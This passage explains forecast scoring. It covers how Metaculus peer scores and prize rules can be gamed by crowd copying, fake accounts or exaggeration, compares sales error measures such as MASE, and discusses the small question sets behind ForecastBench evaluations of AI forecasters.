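In the first row, an early "yes" makes the first week count for the entire score, while a "no" makes it count for only 1/52. The weight of a forecast therefore depends on the outcome, which is the same fault as in a skill score calculated separately for each day. Metaculus uses the second method and fills the remaining weeks with zeros, so someone who correctly predicts an early event may get a disappointingly small score.

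Forecasters can also score well by copying the crowd. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 80% and 90%, and a fourth copies the median, 80%. The copier's peer score is +5.7 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the copier can't lose points. Many Metaculus tournaments therefore hide the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens. Metaculus can also use a spot score, which counts only the forecast in place when the site reveals the crowd's forecast.

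*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a more dishonest method, which is to create fake accounts that make bad forecasts. Suppose a forecaster and ten others all forecast 80%, so that everyone's peer score is 0. Adding ten fake accounts that forecast 1% changes her peer score to +219 if the event happens and −80 if it doesn't. If the chance really is 80%, she gains 159 points on average. The ten honest people gain just as much, so she moves ahead only of people who skipped the question. Fake accounts don't affect baseline scores.

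Prizes for first place reward exaggeration even if the score is proper. Suppose a contest has five independent questions, each with an 80% chance of "yes", and 100 rivals honestly forecast 80% on each. A newcomer who does the same would tie with everyone else for first place. Forecasting 100% on all five questions would worsen the newcomer's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20 but give them a 33% chance of winning outright.

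With 50 questions, that chance falls to 2%. But the newcomer would still win 44% of the time by forecasting 81% on every question, a small exaggeration that barely lowers the expected score. Real rivals don't all give the same forecast, so such a small change would be much less useful against them.

Metaculus divides its prize money among many people, in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score. It does this to encourage people to answer every question and start early. But squaring the total still rewards risk, because someone certain to total 100 points has a squared score of 10,000, while someone with equal chances of 0 and 200 has an average squared score of 20,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, because good and bad luck then largely cancel out.

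### Sales forecasts

Companies often forecast sales of thousands of products at once, and an error of 40 means something different for bread than for saffron. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, for comparing such series. It divides the mean absolute error of the forecasts by the mean absolute error of one-step persistence forecasts on the earlier data.

If weekly bread sales usually change by 50 loaves and the forecasts miss by 40, the MASE is 0.8. If saffron sales usually change by 2 jars and the forecasts miss by 3, it is 1.5. The bread forecasts are better by this measure, although they miss by many more units. As with fixed divisors for weather stations, products with very small divisors can dominate the average.

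The choice of error measure matters for forecasts of sales as well as rain. Suppose a shop is equally likely to sell 10, 20 or 60 units of a product.

| Forecast | Average percentage error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **44%** | 20.0 | 867 |
| 20 (the median) | 56% | **16.7** | 567 |
| 30 (the mean) | 100% | 20.0 | **467** |

Percentage error favours low forecasts because it divides by actual sales. Forecasting 30 when a shop sells 10 gives an error of 200%, but forecasting 10 when it sells 60 gives an error of only 83%. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) favours forecasting the median, as absolute error does.

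Kolassa (2020), in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, concluded that it makes little sense to judge one set of forecasts by several measures. He was commenting on the M4 competition, part of a series of contests in business and economic forecasting. The M4 organizers had ranked entrants by a combination of MASE and a percentage error, which are minimized by different forecasts. The first M competition, published in 1982, had already found that the ranking of methods depended on the error measure. The M5 competition of 2020 used Walmart sales data, in which many products sold nothing on most days. The organizers chose a squared-error measure because absolute error would have rewarded forecasts close to zero.

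Fissler and Ziegel (2018) write in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* that if a company knows what its forecast errors cost, the score should reflect those costs.

### Few questions and no climatology

World events provide far fewer outcomes to score than weather does. The superforecasters' results on market questions rest on 57 resolved questions, whereas the rainfall tests in northern tropical Africa had about 21,000 gauge readings per season. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.035. The questions may also be related, since one ceasefire can settle several of them at once. Collecting more takes time because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes, the ideal test is to ask about the future and wait for the answers.

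For many events there is also no agreed climatology. One ForecastBench question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and there are no records of similar years from which to calculate a probability. Metaculus's 50% baseline avoids this problem but can be very easy to beat. If 10% of the events in a question set happen, someone who always forecasts 10% gets an average baseline score of +53, far above the site's average of +13 as of November 2023. This is the same kind of false skill as in the island experiment, where the forecasters knew only which island was warmer.

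The crowd or the market is a much harder reference to beat, but its accuracy changes. Persistence is no better at predicting tomorrow's temperature than it was 50 years ago. A crowd can improve as better forecasters join it, which lowers a forecaster's peer score even if their own forecasts are as good as ever.

ForecastBench's data questions are closer to weather forecasting because they use the same series repeatedly, and those series have long records. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI models may have an advantage on these questions because they are good at looking up data and working out how often something has happened.

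*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models on events in a simulated world, so evaluators don't have to wait for real events to happen. The choice of score still matters. Some models rank well by Brier score on yes-or-no questions but lower by a form of the CRPS on questions about quantities.
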